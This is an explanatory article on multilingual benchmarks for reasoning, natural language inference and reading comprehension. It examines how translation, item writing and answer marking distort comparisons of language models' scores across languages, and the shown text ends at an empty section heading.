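# Multilingual Benchmarks for Reasoning, Natural Language Inference and Reading Comprehension: How Their Design Affects Comparability

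## What these benchmarks contain and what is compared

A multilingual benchmark is a set of test questions in several languages, each with a known correct answer, that researchers use to measure language models. Each question and its answer in one language is an item. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, to rank it against its rivals and to show how well it works outside English. A model's language gap is its score in English minus its score in another language on the same benchmark. A large gap may mean that the model serves speakers of the other language badly, but some of it can also come from flaws in the test, such as a mistranslated question or a marking program that misreads a decimal comma. How much the test contributes depends on how its makers wrote, translated and marked the items, and on which scores a reader compares.

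### Three kinds of task

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (labelled "neutral"). For example, the premise "Two of the three shops on the square closed before noon" entails "At least one shop on the square closed before noon", contradicts "No shop on the square closed before noon" and leaves open "The third shop sells shoes". The standard multilingual collection of such pairs is *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018).

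A reading comprehension item consists of a passage and a question about it. For example, the passage might read: "The island ferry sails daily in summer. From October to March it sails only on Saturdays." The question is on which day a visitor can take the ferry in January, and the options are Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Saturday. *The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of four-option items like this one in 122 language variants, counting a language twice if it appears in two scripts.

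A mathematics word problem takes several steps of arithmetic and has a numerical answer. "A box holds 12 eggs. Amina buys three boxes and breaks five eggs on the way home. How many whole eggs does she have?" The answer is 31. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi et al., 2022) introduced MGSM, the best-known multilingual set, which contains grade-school problems that take two to eight steps. In addition to these three tasks, several large suites use multiple-choice exam questions, which test a mix of reasoning and subject knowledge.

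The systems being tested have changed more than the tasks. XNLI and XTREME, a 2020 collection that includes it, tested encoders, which are models that turn text into numerical vectors. Developers trained a classifier on labelled English examples and then checked whether it worked in the other languages. General models now receive the question as a prompt, with a few worked examples or none, without being trained on the task. Bandarkar and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2023, while this change was under way. InfoXLM, a small encoder trained on English examples of the task, averaged 56.2% across all 122 language variants, against 51.1% for a prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo. In English, GPT-3.5 Turbo led by 87.7% to 79.3%.

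### Parallel and native benchmarks

XNLI, Belebele and MGSM are parallel benchmarks, so each item has the same intended content in every language. In all three, professional translators worked from English items. This holds constant the topic, the steps of reasoning, the correct answer and the number of items. Conneau and colleagues chose translation because speakers of different languages may have different intuitions about how to write a hypothesis for a given premise, and they did not want that variation in the data. Bandarkar and colleagues argue that translating the questions makes the sets much more similar across languages, so that scores can be compared directly.

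Items intended to be parallel can still differ between languages. A translator can change a quantity without noticing, or word a question so that it resembles the answer more closely than the English did. Parallel items also keep the topics chosen for the source language, so an exam question on United States history keeps that subject when it is translated into Yoruba.

The items of a native benchmark were originally written in the language tested. For *TyDi QA*, Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) asked speakers of 11 languages to write questions whose answers they wanted to know. One Bengali writer asked what sapodilla tastes like, a fruit that English texts seldom mention. For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) gathered questions from local school, university and licensing exams in 52 countries. A native benchmark can use the same task format and collection method in every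 language, and its wording is natural, but the questions differ from language to language. In TyDi QA, a model has to look for the answer in a Wikipedia article, and the article contains a suitable passage for 76% of the Arabic questions but only 24% of the Swahili ones. Clark and colleagues say in their paper that scores cannot be compared across languages.

Native suites made by separate teams are even harder to compare. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) lists such suites for Czech, Polish, Norwegian and several other European languages, and notes that they differ in scope, construction and mix of tasks. Yet native construction is more common than translation. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that 61.4% of the benchmarks used original-language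 content and 13.2% used human translations.

Much of the rest was made with machine translation, which is cheap enough to use on whole test suites in dozens of languages. In *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*, Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues (2024) translated five English test sets with DeepL to make EU20. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) started from a Google Translate version of MMLU, a large English collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and added human translations and corrections for some of the languages. In *PolyMath*, a harder mathematics test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language experts correct GPT-4o's draft translations.

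| Suite | Year | Languages | Items per language | Design | Origin of the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 2018 | 15 | 7,500 | Parallel | Crowd workers wrote English pairs; professionals translated them |
| TyDi QA | 2020 | 11 | 334 to 2,530 in the test set | Native | Speakers of each language wrote questions |
| MGSM | 2022 | 11 | 250 | Parallel | Professionals translated English problems |
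| Belebele | 2023 | 122 variants | 900 | Parallel | Annotators wrote English questions; experts translated them |
| EU20 | 2024 | 20, plus English | About 29,800 over five test sets | Parallel | DeepL translated English test sets |
| INCLUDE | 2024 | 44 | Up to 550 in the base subset | Native | Exam questions from local sources |
| Global MMLU | 2024 | 42 | About 14,000 | Parallel | English exam questions in a mix of human and machine translation |
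| PolyMath | 2025 | 18 | 500 | Parallel | Experts corrected GPT-4o translations; 125 problems come from MGSM |

Tests with the same name can differ. EU20 and Global MMLU each contain their own translation of MMLU, and an older one by ChatGPT is also in circulation. In *BenchMAX*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write that MMLU scores from different studies are often hard to compare because there is no single version. They also found that leading laboratories used MGSM more often than any other dataset in their papers and reports, so its 250 problems have considerable influence.

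### Three comparisons

The results can be arranged in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each language. Someone choosing a model for customers who write in Swahili compares the models by reading down the Swahili column. This comparison only requires that all models answer the same items and are scored by the same method, and that the method does not favor any of them. A native benchmark therefore works as well as a parallel one for this purpose.

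A developer who wants to know which languages need more work compares a single model's scores across languages. This requires the items to be equally hard in both languages, which is a much stronger requirement. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) lists factors other than the language itself that can contribute to a difference in scores: item difficulty, the mix of subjects, translation, the response format, the language the model has to answer in, and earlier exposure to the test.

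Their own experiment removes as many of these as possible. Five models answered the same questions after reading professionally translated versions of the same articles. Only the language of the passage changed, and the models always replied in English. The average score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.078 from 0.456 in English, a loss of about 17%. All five models showed a drop. So language gaps exist in 2026 even under fairly tight control. The gap was smaller for Swahili than for Portuguese, although Swahili has far less digital text. The experiment still partly measures translation quality, since changing the language of a passage requires translating it.

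The remaining comparison is between two models' language gaps. This comparison underlies any claim that one model is "more multilingual" than another, meaning that its score drops less outside English. It uses four scores, two for each model, and faults in the test affect it differently than they affect either of the simpler comparisons.

### What goes into a score

A small equation shows how. Write the score of model $m$ in language $l$, in percentage points, as

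$$Y_{m,l} = A_{m,l} + S_l + D_{m,l} + e_{m,l}$$

Here $A$ is ability, the score the model would get in that language if the items were sound and as hard as the English ones, and the marking were correct. $S$ is a shift that all models share in that language, for example because a translator dropped a number from a problem and no model can solve it. $D$ is a shift specific to one model in one language, as when a model writes its answers in a form the marking program cannot read. The last term, $e$, is noise. On 250 items, a model with a 90% chance of solving each one will usually score within about four points of 90.

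A model's measured ability depends on the task. *DEPART* (2026) statistically separates the effects of the model, the language, the benchmark and their combinations on multilingual scores. On reasoning tests, the combination of model and benchmark accounts for 46.3% of the variance and typically moves a score by about 12 points, twice as much as the model's overall level does. A model's strength at mathematics in Thai is therefore a rather poor predictor of its common-sense reasoning in Thai.

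Suppose that model P has an ability of 90 in English and 84 in Turkish, and that model Q has 80 in English and 70 in Turkish. Suppose also that the English test is sound and there is no noise.

| Turkish test | P's score | Q's score | P's lead in Turkish | P's gap | Q's gap | P's gap minus Q's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 84 | 70 | 14 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Shared shift of −8 | 76 | 62 | 14 | 14 | 18 | −4 |
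| The same, and a further −20 for P alone | 56 | 62 | −6 | 34 | 18 | 16 |

The shared shift lowers both models' Turkish scores by eight points, so P's lead in Turkish stays at 14 and the ranking doesn't change. Both language gaps grow by eight points, which makes P's gap appear more than twice its true size. The difference between the two gaps is unaffected, because each observed gap contains the term $S_{en} - S_l$, which is the same for every model and cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other. The fault that affects only P does not cancel in any of these comparisons. P falls behind Q in Turkish, and its measured gap is 34 points instead of 6, so it appears to lose more than Q outside English when it actually loses less.

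The same reasoning applies to a native benchmark that includes English. Using different questions in each language amounts to a large shared shift in scores, of unknown size. This invalidates the comparison of languages but, in principle, not the other two comparisons.

Both kinds of shift appear in real scores. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) ran 11 models on MGSM as released, and every model scored lower in French than in English, by 5.6 to 17.6 points. After they corrected faulty items and the program that extracts answers from the models' output, no model's French gap was above 4 points. The original drop was mostly a shared shift, because it affected every model and largely disappeared when the test was repaired.

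Before the repairs, nobody could have told this from the scores. If all models do worse in a language, the items may be faulty, or all the developers may have had too little text in that language to train on. Either would produce the same pattern of scores. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that has models translate sentences out of English and back, presents its cross-language scores as the performance a user would experience. It states that it cannot determine how much of a difference comes from the model and how much from the language pair. Separating such causes takes evidence other than the scores, such as a check of the items by bilingual readers.

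The French shift also varied between models. GPT-5's gap fell from 17.6 points to 1.2, and DeepSeek R1's fell from 5.6 to 0.8. On the released test, GPT-5 seemed to lose about three times as much in French as DeepSeek R1, but the difference between their gaps then shrank from 12 points to 0.4.

The clearest model-specific shift was in Bengali. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 45.2% there, far below the smaller Gemma 3 12B at 74.0%. The main reason was that the Gemma models often wrote their answers in Bengali digits, which the marking program counted as wrong. With corrected items and marking, the larger model scored 91.2% and the smaller one 85.6%. The larger model's language gap fell from 53.2 points to 8.8, while the smaller model's fell from 20.4 to 11.6, so the larger model now had the smaller gap.

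The general size of such effects is harder to estimate. *DEPART* attributes 7 to 9% of the variance in scores to the combination of model and language, with a typical size of four to five points. That figure includes both marking faults and real differences, such as one developer having trained on more Bengali text than another, so it is not an estimate of error. It does show that differences between language gaps are often small enough for a single model-specific fault to outweigh them.

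Cancelling the shared shift assumes that every model loses the same number of points, but harder wording lowers the scores of very strong models less. Suppose translation makes the items harder, so that each model's odds of a correct answer fall to a third. A model at 75% has odds of 3 to 1, which become 1 to 1, and its score drops to 50%. A model at 98% has odds of 49 to 1, and its score drops only to about 94%. Neither model is any weaker in the language, so comparing their gaps of 25 and 4 points is misleading, although the stronger model still ranks first. For two models at 70% and 75%, the losses would be 26 and 25 points, and subtracting the gaps would work well enough.

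MGSM scores have reached that upper end. In 2022, Shi and colleagues' best result was an average of 55%, with Google's PaLM. Peter and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score between 98% and 100% in all 11 languages on the corrected version. A difference of two points on this test is five problems. When scores are this high, a small gap between English and another language may mean that the model handles both equally well, or only that the problems are too easy to reveal a weakness.

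Wang and colleagues built PolyMath with four levels of difficulty for this reason, but scores on its harder levels can instead be too low for a useful comparison. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) left out the top level, which consists of Olympiad and frontier mathematics, because its models scored so low in every language that the gaps between languages were not meaningful. The right level depends on the models being compared and has to be chosen again as they improve.

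## Writing and collecting items: reading comprehension

The difficulty of a reading comprehension item depends partly on whether its writer could see the passage. Writers with the passage open tend to reuse its words, while people who want to know something and have not yet found the answer use their own words and may ask something the passage only half answers. People who build multilingual sets also have to decide whether to translate passages or find existing texts in each language. XQuAD, MLQA and TyDi QA differ on both points. In all three, the answer is usually a span, a stretch of text that the model has to find in the passage.

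### Where passages and questions come from

*On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019) introduced XQuAD, a translation of part of SQuAD. SQuAD is an English dataset of questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. The researchers randomly chose five paragraphs from each of 48 SQuAD articles, 240 in all, with 1,190 questions. Professional translators translated the paragraphs and questions into ten languages, including Greek, Hindi and Thai. The researchers split the work for each language into ten batches, which different people may have translated, and kept everything from one article in the same batch so that its wording would be consistent.

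Every language therefore has the same passages, questions and answers, but the passages were translated rather than originally written in the language tested. Translators tend to keep English word order even where the target language is flexible, and to write more formally than native authors. These traits are called translationese. Clark and colleagues argue that they make a test more like English, which inflates the scores of models that learned the task from English examples and makes their performance gaps between languages look smaller than they are.

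Lewis, Oğuz and colleagues (2019) wanted *MLQA* to use passages that real authors had written. A program compared Wikipedia articles on the same topic in different languages and picked out sentences with the same or nearly the same meaning. Crowd workers read the English paragraph around one of these sentences and wrote a question whose answer lay in the sentence. Professional translators then translated the question and marked the answer in the matching sentence of the other article. The rest of the paragraph could differ from the English one. If a translator found no answer, the item was dropped for that language, which removed 6.6% of the items in Vietnamese and 21.9% in German.

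Only 1,340 sentences appeared in all seven of MLQA's languages, and many of those came from the openings of articles, so Lewis and colleagues used sentences that appeared in English and three other languages. As a result, each target language has its own selection of 5,000 to 6,000 of the 12,738 English items. German and Hindi share only 1,593 items, less than a third of either set, so their scores come mostly from different questions even though MLQA counts as a parallel benchmark. A careful comparison of the two languages would use only the shared items.

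The passages also include translations that look like native text. Volunteers often translate Wikipedia articles from English, as Lewis and colleagues acknowledge, and the program sometimes found these translations. Clark and colleagues add that a program of this kind may give an advantage to language models that resemble it or were trained on the same parallel text.

For TyDi QA, Clark and colleagues showed each writer the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked for a question that those characters did not answer. The question could be only loosely related to the text. For example, someone who read that an apple is a fruit might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. The researchers then paired each question with the top result of a Google search restricted to Wikipedia in the writer's language. Annotators marked the paragraph in that article that answered the question and the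 shortest sufficient answer within it, or recorded that there was none. Questions collected this way are vaguer than exam questions. Someone who asks "What is sugar made from?", for instance, may want a chemical formula or the name of a plant.

The baseline results show that the languages of TyDi QA differ greatly as tests. Multilingual BERT, an encoder that Clark and colleagues trained on all the languages together, scored 74.3 out of 100 for short answers in Telugu and 44.0 in English. Human annotators, scored against each other, reached 93.3 in Telugu and 54.4 in English. Telugu had two advantages unrelated to how well BERT handles the two languages. Its questions evidently had answers that people could agree on, and the model had seen more than twice as many training questions in Telugu.

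### Why a visible passage makes a question easier

The passage about the island ferry says that it sails daily in summer but only on Saturdays "from October to March." A question writer with the passage in view may well ask, "On which day does the island ferry sail from October to March?" A program can find the right sentence by counting shared words, without any knowledge of ferries or months. A traveler who has not seen the timetable would ask, "Can I get to the island in January?" Answering this requires knowing that January falls between October and March and that a ferry is a way of getting to an island.

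Clark and colleagues measured this overlap by counting the words a question shares with the 200 characters around its answer. For TyDi QA, they used a simplified version that supplies the paragraph containing the answer, as the other two datasets do.

| Average number of shared words | English | Arabic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | 1.52 | 1.29 | 1.13 |
| MLQA | 0.91 | 0.61 | not included |
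| TyDi QA | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

MLQA's lower count compared with XQuAD is probably due in part to a filter. Lewis and colleagues discarded questions if more than half of their wording appeared in the matched sentence. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) points out that translators of both sets saw the text containing the answer while they translated the question. This is why translation did not remove the overlap. Translators who work on the parts separately pick different words for the same thing, which matters a good deal in natural language inference.

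The table also shows less overlap in Russian than in English on the same XQuAD items, at least partly because of grammar. In a Russian example from TyDi QA, the planet Uranus appears as "Уран" in the question and "Ураном" in the passage because the two sentences require different cases. Even a perfect translation into Russian can therefore remove a clue that the English item offered. A model that relies on matching words will lose more than one that doesn't, so the effect can distort a comparison of two models' language gaps as well as a comparison of languages.

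It is less certain how much current models rely on such clues. Clark and colleagues noted in 2020 that models had mostly solved the sets whose question writers saw the answer, such as SQuAD, while sets whose writers had not seen it remained hard. But those sets also differ in other ways, including much longer texts. Lewis and colleagues tested this more directly by asking questions in one language about passages in another, which removes most shared words. The score of XLM, an encoder of the time, fell by only 8.2 points on average. With Hindi passages, it rose from 48.8 with Hindi questions to 59.6 with English ones. XLM had learned the task from English questions, and it apparently had more trouble understanding Hindi questions than doing without matching words.

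### Marking a span

The usual scores for spans are exact match and F1. Exact match gives 1 if the reply and the reference answer are identical after some cleaning, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reply has $p$ words, the reference has $r$, and they have $c$ in common, then precision is $c/p$, recall is $c/r$, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2c}{p + r}$$

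Suppose the reference is "the harbor office" and the model replies "the harbor office near the old bridge". The cleaning step deletes articles, which leaves two words in the reference and five in the reply. Both reference words appear in the reply, so precision is 2/5, recall is 1, and F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57. Exact match is 0. The score for a benchmark is the average over its items, often multiplied by 100.

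The formula depends on what counts as a word, which differs between languages. A Finnish passage in TyDi QA traces the seven-day week to Babylonia, and "from Babylonia" is a single word in Finnish, "Babyloniasta". The answer "Babylonia" scores 0.67 against the English reference "from Babylonia" but 0 against the Finnish "Babyloniasta". A model that selects a span avoids this problem because it copies the ending with the word, but a model that writes its answer freely can give the dictionary form instead. The XQuAD prompt in *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) therefore includes an instruction to extract the answer without modification. The score then also depends on how strictly the model follows that instruction.

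Articles cause a similar difference. SQuAD's scoring script deletes only English articles. Lewis and colleagues extended this to Spanish, German and Vietnamese, where articles are separate words. In Arabic the article is attached to the noun, so "flag" and "the flag" count as different answers, although they count as the same answer in English.

Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces treats a whole Chinese answer as one word, and F1 becomes exact match. Lewis and colleagues therefore segmented Chinese more finely, largely by character. But Beijing (北京) and Nanjing (南京) share one of two characters, so the wrong city earns 0.5, where in English it would earn 0. Clark and colleagues left Thai and Japanese out of the simplified TyDi QA because missing spaces break some existing tools. In the main version, they measure overlap in bytes instead of words.

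The choice between the two scores changes the language gaps considerably, as XLM's results on MLQA show.

| Language | F1 | Exact match | Gap to English, F1 | Gap to English, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.9 | 62.4 | | |
| German | 62.2 | 47.6 | 12.7 | 14.8 |
| Chinese | 61.1 | 39.6 | 13.8 | 22.8 |
| Hindi | 48.8 | 27.3 | 26.1 | 35.1 |

When the same replies are scored both ways, German and Chinese are nearly level on F1 but eight points apart on exact match. Lewis and colleagues read the replies that failed exact match and found that 39% were completely wrong, 49% partly overlapped with the reference, 7% were acceptable although they shared no words with it, and the rest were annotation errors. These proportions varied little between languages, so there is no sign that the marking was grossly unfair to one of them.

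The number of reference answers also affects scores. SQuAD has several per question and scores each reply against the closest one. When Lewis and colleagues kept only one, as in MLQA, the F1 score of the English model BERT-Large on SQuAD fell from 91.0 to 84.8, although its replies were the same. F1 scores from two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable, even in one language.

### Belebele: multiple choice in 122 variants

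Because answer spans are sensitive to word forms, Bandarkar and colleagues gave each Belebele question four options instead. The model only has to name a letter, although extracting that letter from its reply brings other difficulties. The passages come from FLORES-200, a collection made for testing machine translation. To build it, professionals translated English texts from a volunteer-run news site, children's library and travel guide. Belebele uses 488 of these passages, which average 79 words in English, and has one or two questions on each.

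Annotators at a language services company wrote the questions in English, over five rounds with feedback. Each question had to be answerable from the passage alone but not without it. If the right option repeated the passage word for word, some wrong options had to do so as well. The annotators also had to avoid double negatives and vague words such as "very". One passage is about how flying helped insects escape enemies and find food and mates, and how folding their wings back lets most of them hide in small places. The question is what folding the wings increases, and the options are food supply, hiding spaces, finding mates and flight speed. All four relate to the passage, so looking for familiar words doesn't help.

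Bandarkar and colleagues then tested statistically for shortcuts, such as right answers sharing more words with the passage than wrong ones, and filtered out about 20% of the questions in the last round. A simple classifier that uses the words but not their order got 28% right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. On MCTest, an older English set, it got 44%. Four of the researchers answered about 30 questions each and averaged 97.6%.

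People fluent in English and the target language translated the questions and options, and a second person proofread them. The translators had to follow the choices made in the existing FLORES translation of the passage, even where they disagreed. One Hungarian passage has "Jesus" instead of the Hungarian "Jézus", so the question about it has "Jesus" too. Bandarkar and colleagues knew that this rule could add to translationese but used it because a question that names something differently from the passage would be harder than the English original.

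Belebele thus keeps the topics, answer format and chance score the same in all 122 variants, but it does not establish that the items are equally hard. Bandarkar and colleagues checked for shortcuts at the English stage, and the 97.6% is a score for English, so there is no comparable figure for a fluent reader of Wolof or Khmer. The translators also found errors in the FLORES passages, especially in low-resource languages, which Bandarkar and colleagues could not correct because the collection was already public. They warn that scores in other languages may not be directly comparable to English ones, which qualifies their argument that translating the questions allows direct comparison. All the topics come from English texts, so the items do not cover what people read about in each language.

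One of their experiments helps to separate the model's difficulty with the languages from flaws in the translated items. Meta's Llama 2 Chat averaged 44.1% across 91 languages, against 78.8% in English. Machine-translating the same items back into English raised the average to 57.1%. Machine translation cannot restore information that the items had lost, so at least 13 points of the 35-point gap came from the model's difficulty with the languages. The other 22 could come from the original translation, the translation back, or both.

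Because the passages are public, models may have trained on them, which makes their scores harder to compare. BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model, had trained on translating FLORES, so Bandarkar and colleagues left it out of their analysis. They could not check what data GPT-3.5 Turbo had trained on. Their scores all date from 2023 and are weak evidence of how current models rank.

### Changing only the language of the passage

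The August 2026 study by da Silva and Eicher tests current models and avoids several of these problems. Scores fell by about 17% outside English. The researchers drew 150 articles from a larger collection and gave each model the whole article in one of 18 languages. Questions, reference answers and replies stayed in English, so the marking program did not have to process Finnish endings or Chinese characters, and a model could not lose points for writing Aymara badly. The main result uses questions that require inference, combining several paragraphs, or interpreting the article's purpose.

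| Model | Gap between English and the 16 target languages |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.062 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.063 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.078 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.084 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.101 |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest gap but also the highest English score, 0.489. Subtracting the gap gives 0.388 outside English, slightly above the five-model average of 0.378. That score matters more than the gap to someone choosing a model for readers of these languages.

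Part of the gap may come from wording. The reference answers are in English and based on the English article, so a model that reads the English version can reuse its exact words. A model that reads the Portuguese version has to translate, and loses F1 whenever it picks a synonym. This would help to explain why even Portuguese, which has plenty of digital text, shows a gap of 0.061. It would also fit the difference between question types, since the gap was 0.242 for questions about a detail stated in the text and only 0.044 for questions about the article's purpose. Da Silva and Eicher report that scoring answers by meaning reduced the loss but did not remove it, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

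Comparing the other languages with Portuguese instead of English largely avoids this problem, because a model has to translate in either case. The average additional loss is then only 0.016, but it is 0.043 for Fon, a language of West Africa, 0.048 for Aymara and 0.059 for Ayacucho Quechua. In a small side experiment with 36 questions, four models scored 0.285 without any article, from general knowledge and guessing. The English article added 0.147 and the Portuguese one 0.087, but the Fon one added only 0.006, so it barely helped.

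Here too, the size of the gap depended on where the questions came from. A DeepSeek model wrote the questions behind the main result. The collection's editors had also written questions for human readers, each tied to a particular paragraph, and the gap on these was 0.152, about twice as large. The texts and models were the same, so a figure like "17% worse outside English" depends on the questions as much as on the models.

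There are other reasons for caution. All the articles come from the Watchtower Online Library, which holds the religious publications of Jehovah's Witnesses. One of the five models tested was another DeepSeek model. The main figure is the difference between two overall averages, not an average of differences between matched items. Human raters preferred the reply based on the higher-resource language in 61.6% of 138 clear choices, which supports the direction of the result. But when they rated single replies for adequacy, their agreement was barely above chance.

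Da Silva and Eicher also repeated the test on FLORES-200, the source of Belebele's passages, with three of the models and a somewhat different mix of questions. The average gap was 0.136, and the languages ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.76 on questions of the same type). So in 2026 models still do considerably worse on this kind of text when it is not in English. The gaps were again largest in Fon (0.300), Aymara (0.281) and Ayacucho Quechua (0.238). None of the three is among Belebele's 122 variants, so even a very high Belebele average would not reflect these weaknesses.

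## Translating sentence pairs and copying labels: natural language inference

Belebele's translators had to word each question to match its passage, whereas XNLI's translated the premise and hypothesis of each pair separately. The answer to an XNLI item is the relation between the two sentences, which can change even if both translations are good.

### Building XNLI

XNLI extends MultiNLI, an English collection with 392,702 training pairs. MultiNLI's own test items were private, so Conneau and colleagues collected new ones in the same way. They took 250 sentences from each of ten sources, including telephone conversations, government documents, letters and the novel *Captain Blood*. For each sentence, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels, making 7,500 pairs. Four more workers then labelled each pair, and at least three of the five people agreed on 93% of them. But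 Artetxe and colleagues point out that the published label is the one the writer intended, so the four extra labels don't affect scoring.

The researchers then had the sentences professionally translated into 14 languages and copied the English labels to the translations. This kept the data similar across languages and let them use workers who already knew the task instead of training new ones for each language. It also allows a premise in one language to be paired with a hypothesis in any other. They had each premise and hypothesis translated separately so that translators would not add context from the premise to the hypothesis.

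To check the copied labels, two bilingual annotators labelled 100 pairs each in English and in French, without seeing the English source of any French pair. Their answers matched the original label for 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones. Conneau and colleagues concluded that the translations had preserved the relations. But with samples this small, the true difference could easily be seven points larger or smaller than the two points observed. French is also one of the easiest languages to find good translators for, so the check is weak evidence about Swahili or Urdu.

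They did find one pair whose correct label had changed in translation. The English hypothesis used "upright" as something that follows from "standing", but the Chinese translation says "sitting upright". Suppose the premise is "The man was standing by the window" and the hypothesis is "The man was upright". A translator who sees only the hypothesis doesn't know that the man is standing, so "sitting upright" looks correct, but it contradicts the premise. A model that correctly answers "contradiction" for the Chinese pair is marked wrong, because the copied label is still "entailment".

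A short calculation shows what such items do to scores. Suppose that a share $d$ of the labels no longer fits, that a model answers correctly for the text in front of it with probability $a$, and that its mistakes fall equally on the two wrong labels. On the changed items it earns a point only if it happens to make the right mistake, so

$$\text{score} = (1-d)\,a + d\,\frac{1-a}{2} = a\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}d\right) + \tfrac{d}{2}$$

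If a tenth of the labels have changed, a model with an ability of 90% scores 81.5% and a model with an ability of 60% scores 56%. Their order stays the same, but the better model loses 8.5 points and the weaker one only 4. Changed labels therefore exaggerate language gaps most for good models, whereas harder wording lowers the scores of very strong models less than those of weaker ones.

### Word overlap and the ranking of transfer methods

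Translating the premise and hypothesis separately can reduce the number of words they share, even when every label stays correct. For example, the premise "The doctor parked her car outside the clinic" and the hypothesis "The doctor has a car" share the words "doctor" and "car". A Spanish translator may write "médica" and "coche" in the premise but "doctora" and "auto" in the hypothesis. All four words are correct and the label is still entailment, but the sentences no longer share any of their main words. Encoders trained on English pairs tend to predict entailment when the sentences share many words, because crowd workers often write an entailed hypothesis by leaving out parts of the premise.

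Artetxe and colleagues measured how much this affects scores. They used two encoders, RoBERTa, which is built for English, and XLM-R, which covers 100 languages. At the time, researchers had three main ways of applying English training data to other languages. In translate-test, a program translates the test items into English and a model trained on English classifies them. In translate-train, a program translates the training pairs into the target language and the model learns from those. In zero-shot transfer, a multilingual model learns from English pairs and then classifies items in the target language directly. (With prompted models, "zero-shot" means a prompt without worked examples.)

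The researchers changed only the training text. In one version, they translated the English pairs into Spanish or Finnish and back. The resulting pairs had roughly the same content, but the words in the two sentences matched less closely because each sentence was translated separately. In another version, the models trained on the machine-translated Spanish or Finnish. Each sentence always had the same translation, so the models did not simply benefit from more varied data.

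Training on sentence pairs back-translated through Finnish raised RoBERTa's translate-test accuracy on XNLI's development items from 77.7% to 82.3%, averaged over all 15 languages. The same training data raised XLM-R's zero-shot accuracy from 81.0% to 83.2%. Training XLM-R on the Finnish pairs instead raised it to 83.4%, although Finnish is not one of XNLI's languages.

To test whether the models had improved in general or only on translated text, the researchers needed untranslated items. They took premises from five Spanish websites, including a newspaper and a literature blog, and asked native speakers to write the hypotheses. Professionals then translated the 2,490 pairs into English, the opposite direction from XNLI.

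| XLM-R's accuracy on | Trained on original English | Trained on back-translated English (via Finnish) | Trained on machine-translated Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, English (original) | 90.5 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| XNLI, Spanish (translated) | 85.5 | 86.5 | 87.1 |
| New set, Spanish (original) | 81.0 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| New set, English (translated) | 77.5 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

Training on translated text improves results on both translated sets, even the English one, but not on the two original sets. In the first column, XLM-R scores 5.0 points higher in English than in Spanish on XNLI, but 3.5 points lower in English on the new set, even though it learned the task in English. If reading Spanish lowers the score by $g$ points and reading a translation lowers it by $t$ points, and both effects are the same in the two sets, then $g + t = 5.0$ and $g - t = -3.5$. This gives 0.75 points for Spanish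 and 4.25 for translation. The assumption of equal effects is rough, since the two sets contain different kinds of text, but the result suggests that translation accounts for most of the Spanish gap on XNLI.

The models' errors point to word overlap as a main cause. A third of the pairs are entailments in every language. XLM-R predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English pairs but for only 27.0% of the others, and chose "neutral" too often instead. When the researchers shifted its decision thresholds so that each label came up as often as it should, its average rose from 81.0% to 82.4%. That is more than half of the improvement, without any new training. (This first adjustment used the answers to the items it was scored on, so it serves as a diagnosis.)

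They also tested the models on English pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. RoBERTa got 64.9% right after ordinary training and 80.6% after training on back-translated text, so the new training made it less dependent on this shortcut. But it also became worse at some of the inferences the task is supposed to test. Its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 56.6% on antonyms and from 65.7% to 57.2% on reasoning about numbers.

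These results undercut the earlier rankings of transfer methods. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues found translate-test best in every target language. In Swahili, for example, it reached 61.8%, against 58.2% for translate-train and 55.7% for their best multilingual encoder. With the stronger models of 2020, translate-test came last. Translate-train with machine translations into all the target languages averaged 82.4% on the test set, zero-shot transfer 80.1% and translate-test 77.8%. Translate-train's advantage came from training on translated text, which resembled the translated test items. The usual explanation had been that it teaches a model the task in the language of the test, but XLM-R also reached 82.4% after training on Finnish pairs alone.

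Translate-test had the opposite problem. Its models had trained on original English, but its test items had been translated twice, once by a person and once by a program. With back-translated training data and adjusted thresholds, it reached 82.1%, against 82.9% for the best zero-shot result, which reduced its deficit from 4.6 points to 0.8. The original ranking had partly reflected how closely each method's training text resembled a translation. Unlike a fault shared by all systems, this advantage differs from system to system, so it can change their order within a single language.

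Artetxe and colleagues therefore recommend giving English and the other languages the same kind of text. Test makers can write original items in every language, or start from a language other than English so that the English version is also a translation. If they translate from English, they should translate whole documents to keep the wording consistent.

### Errors in the human translations

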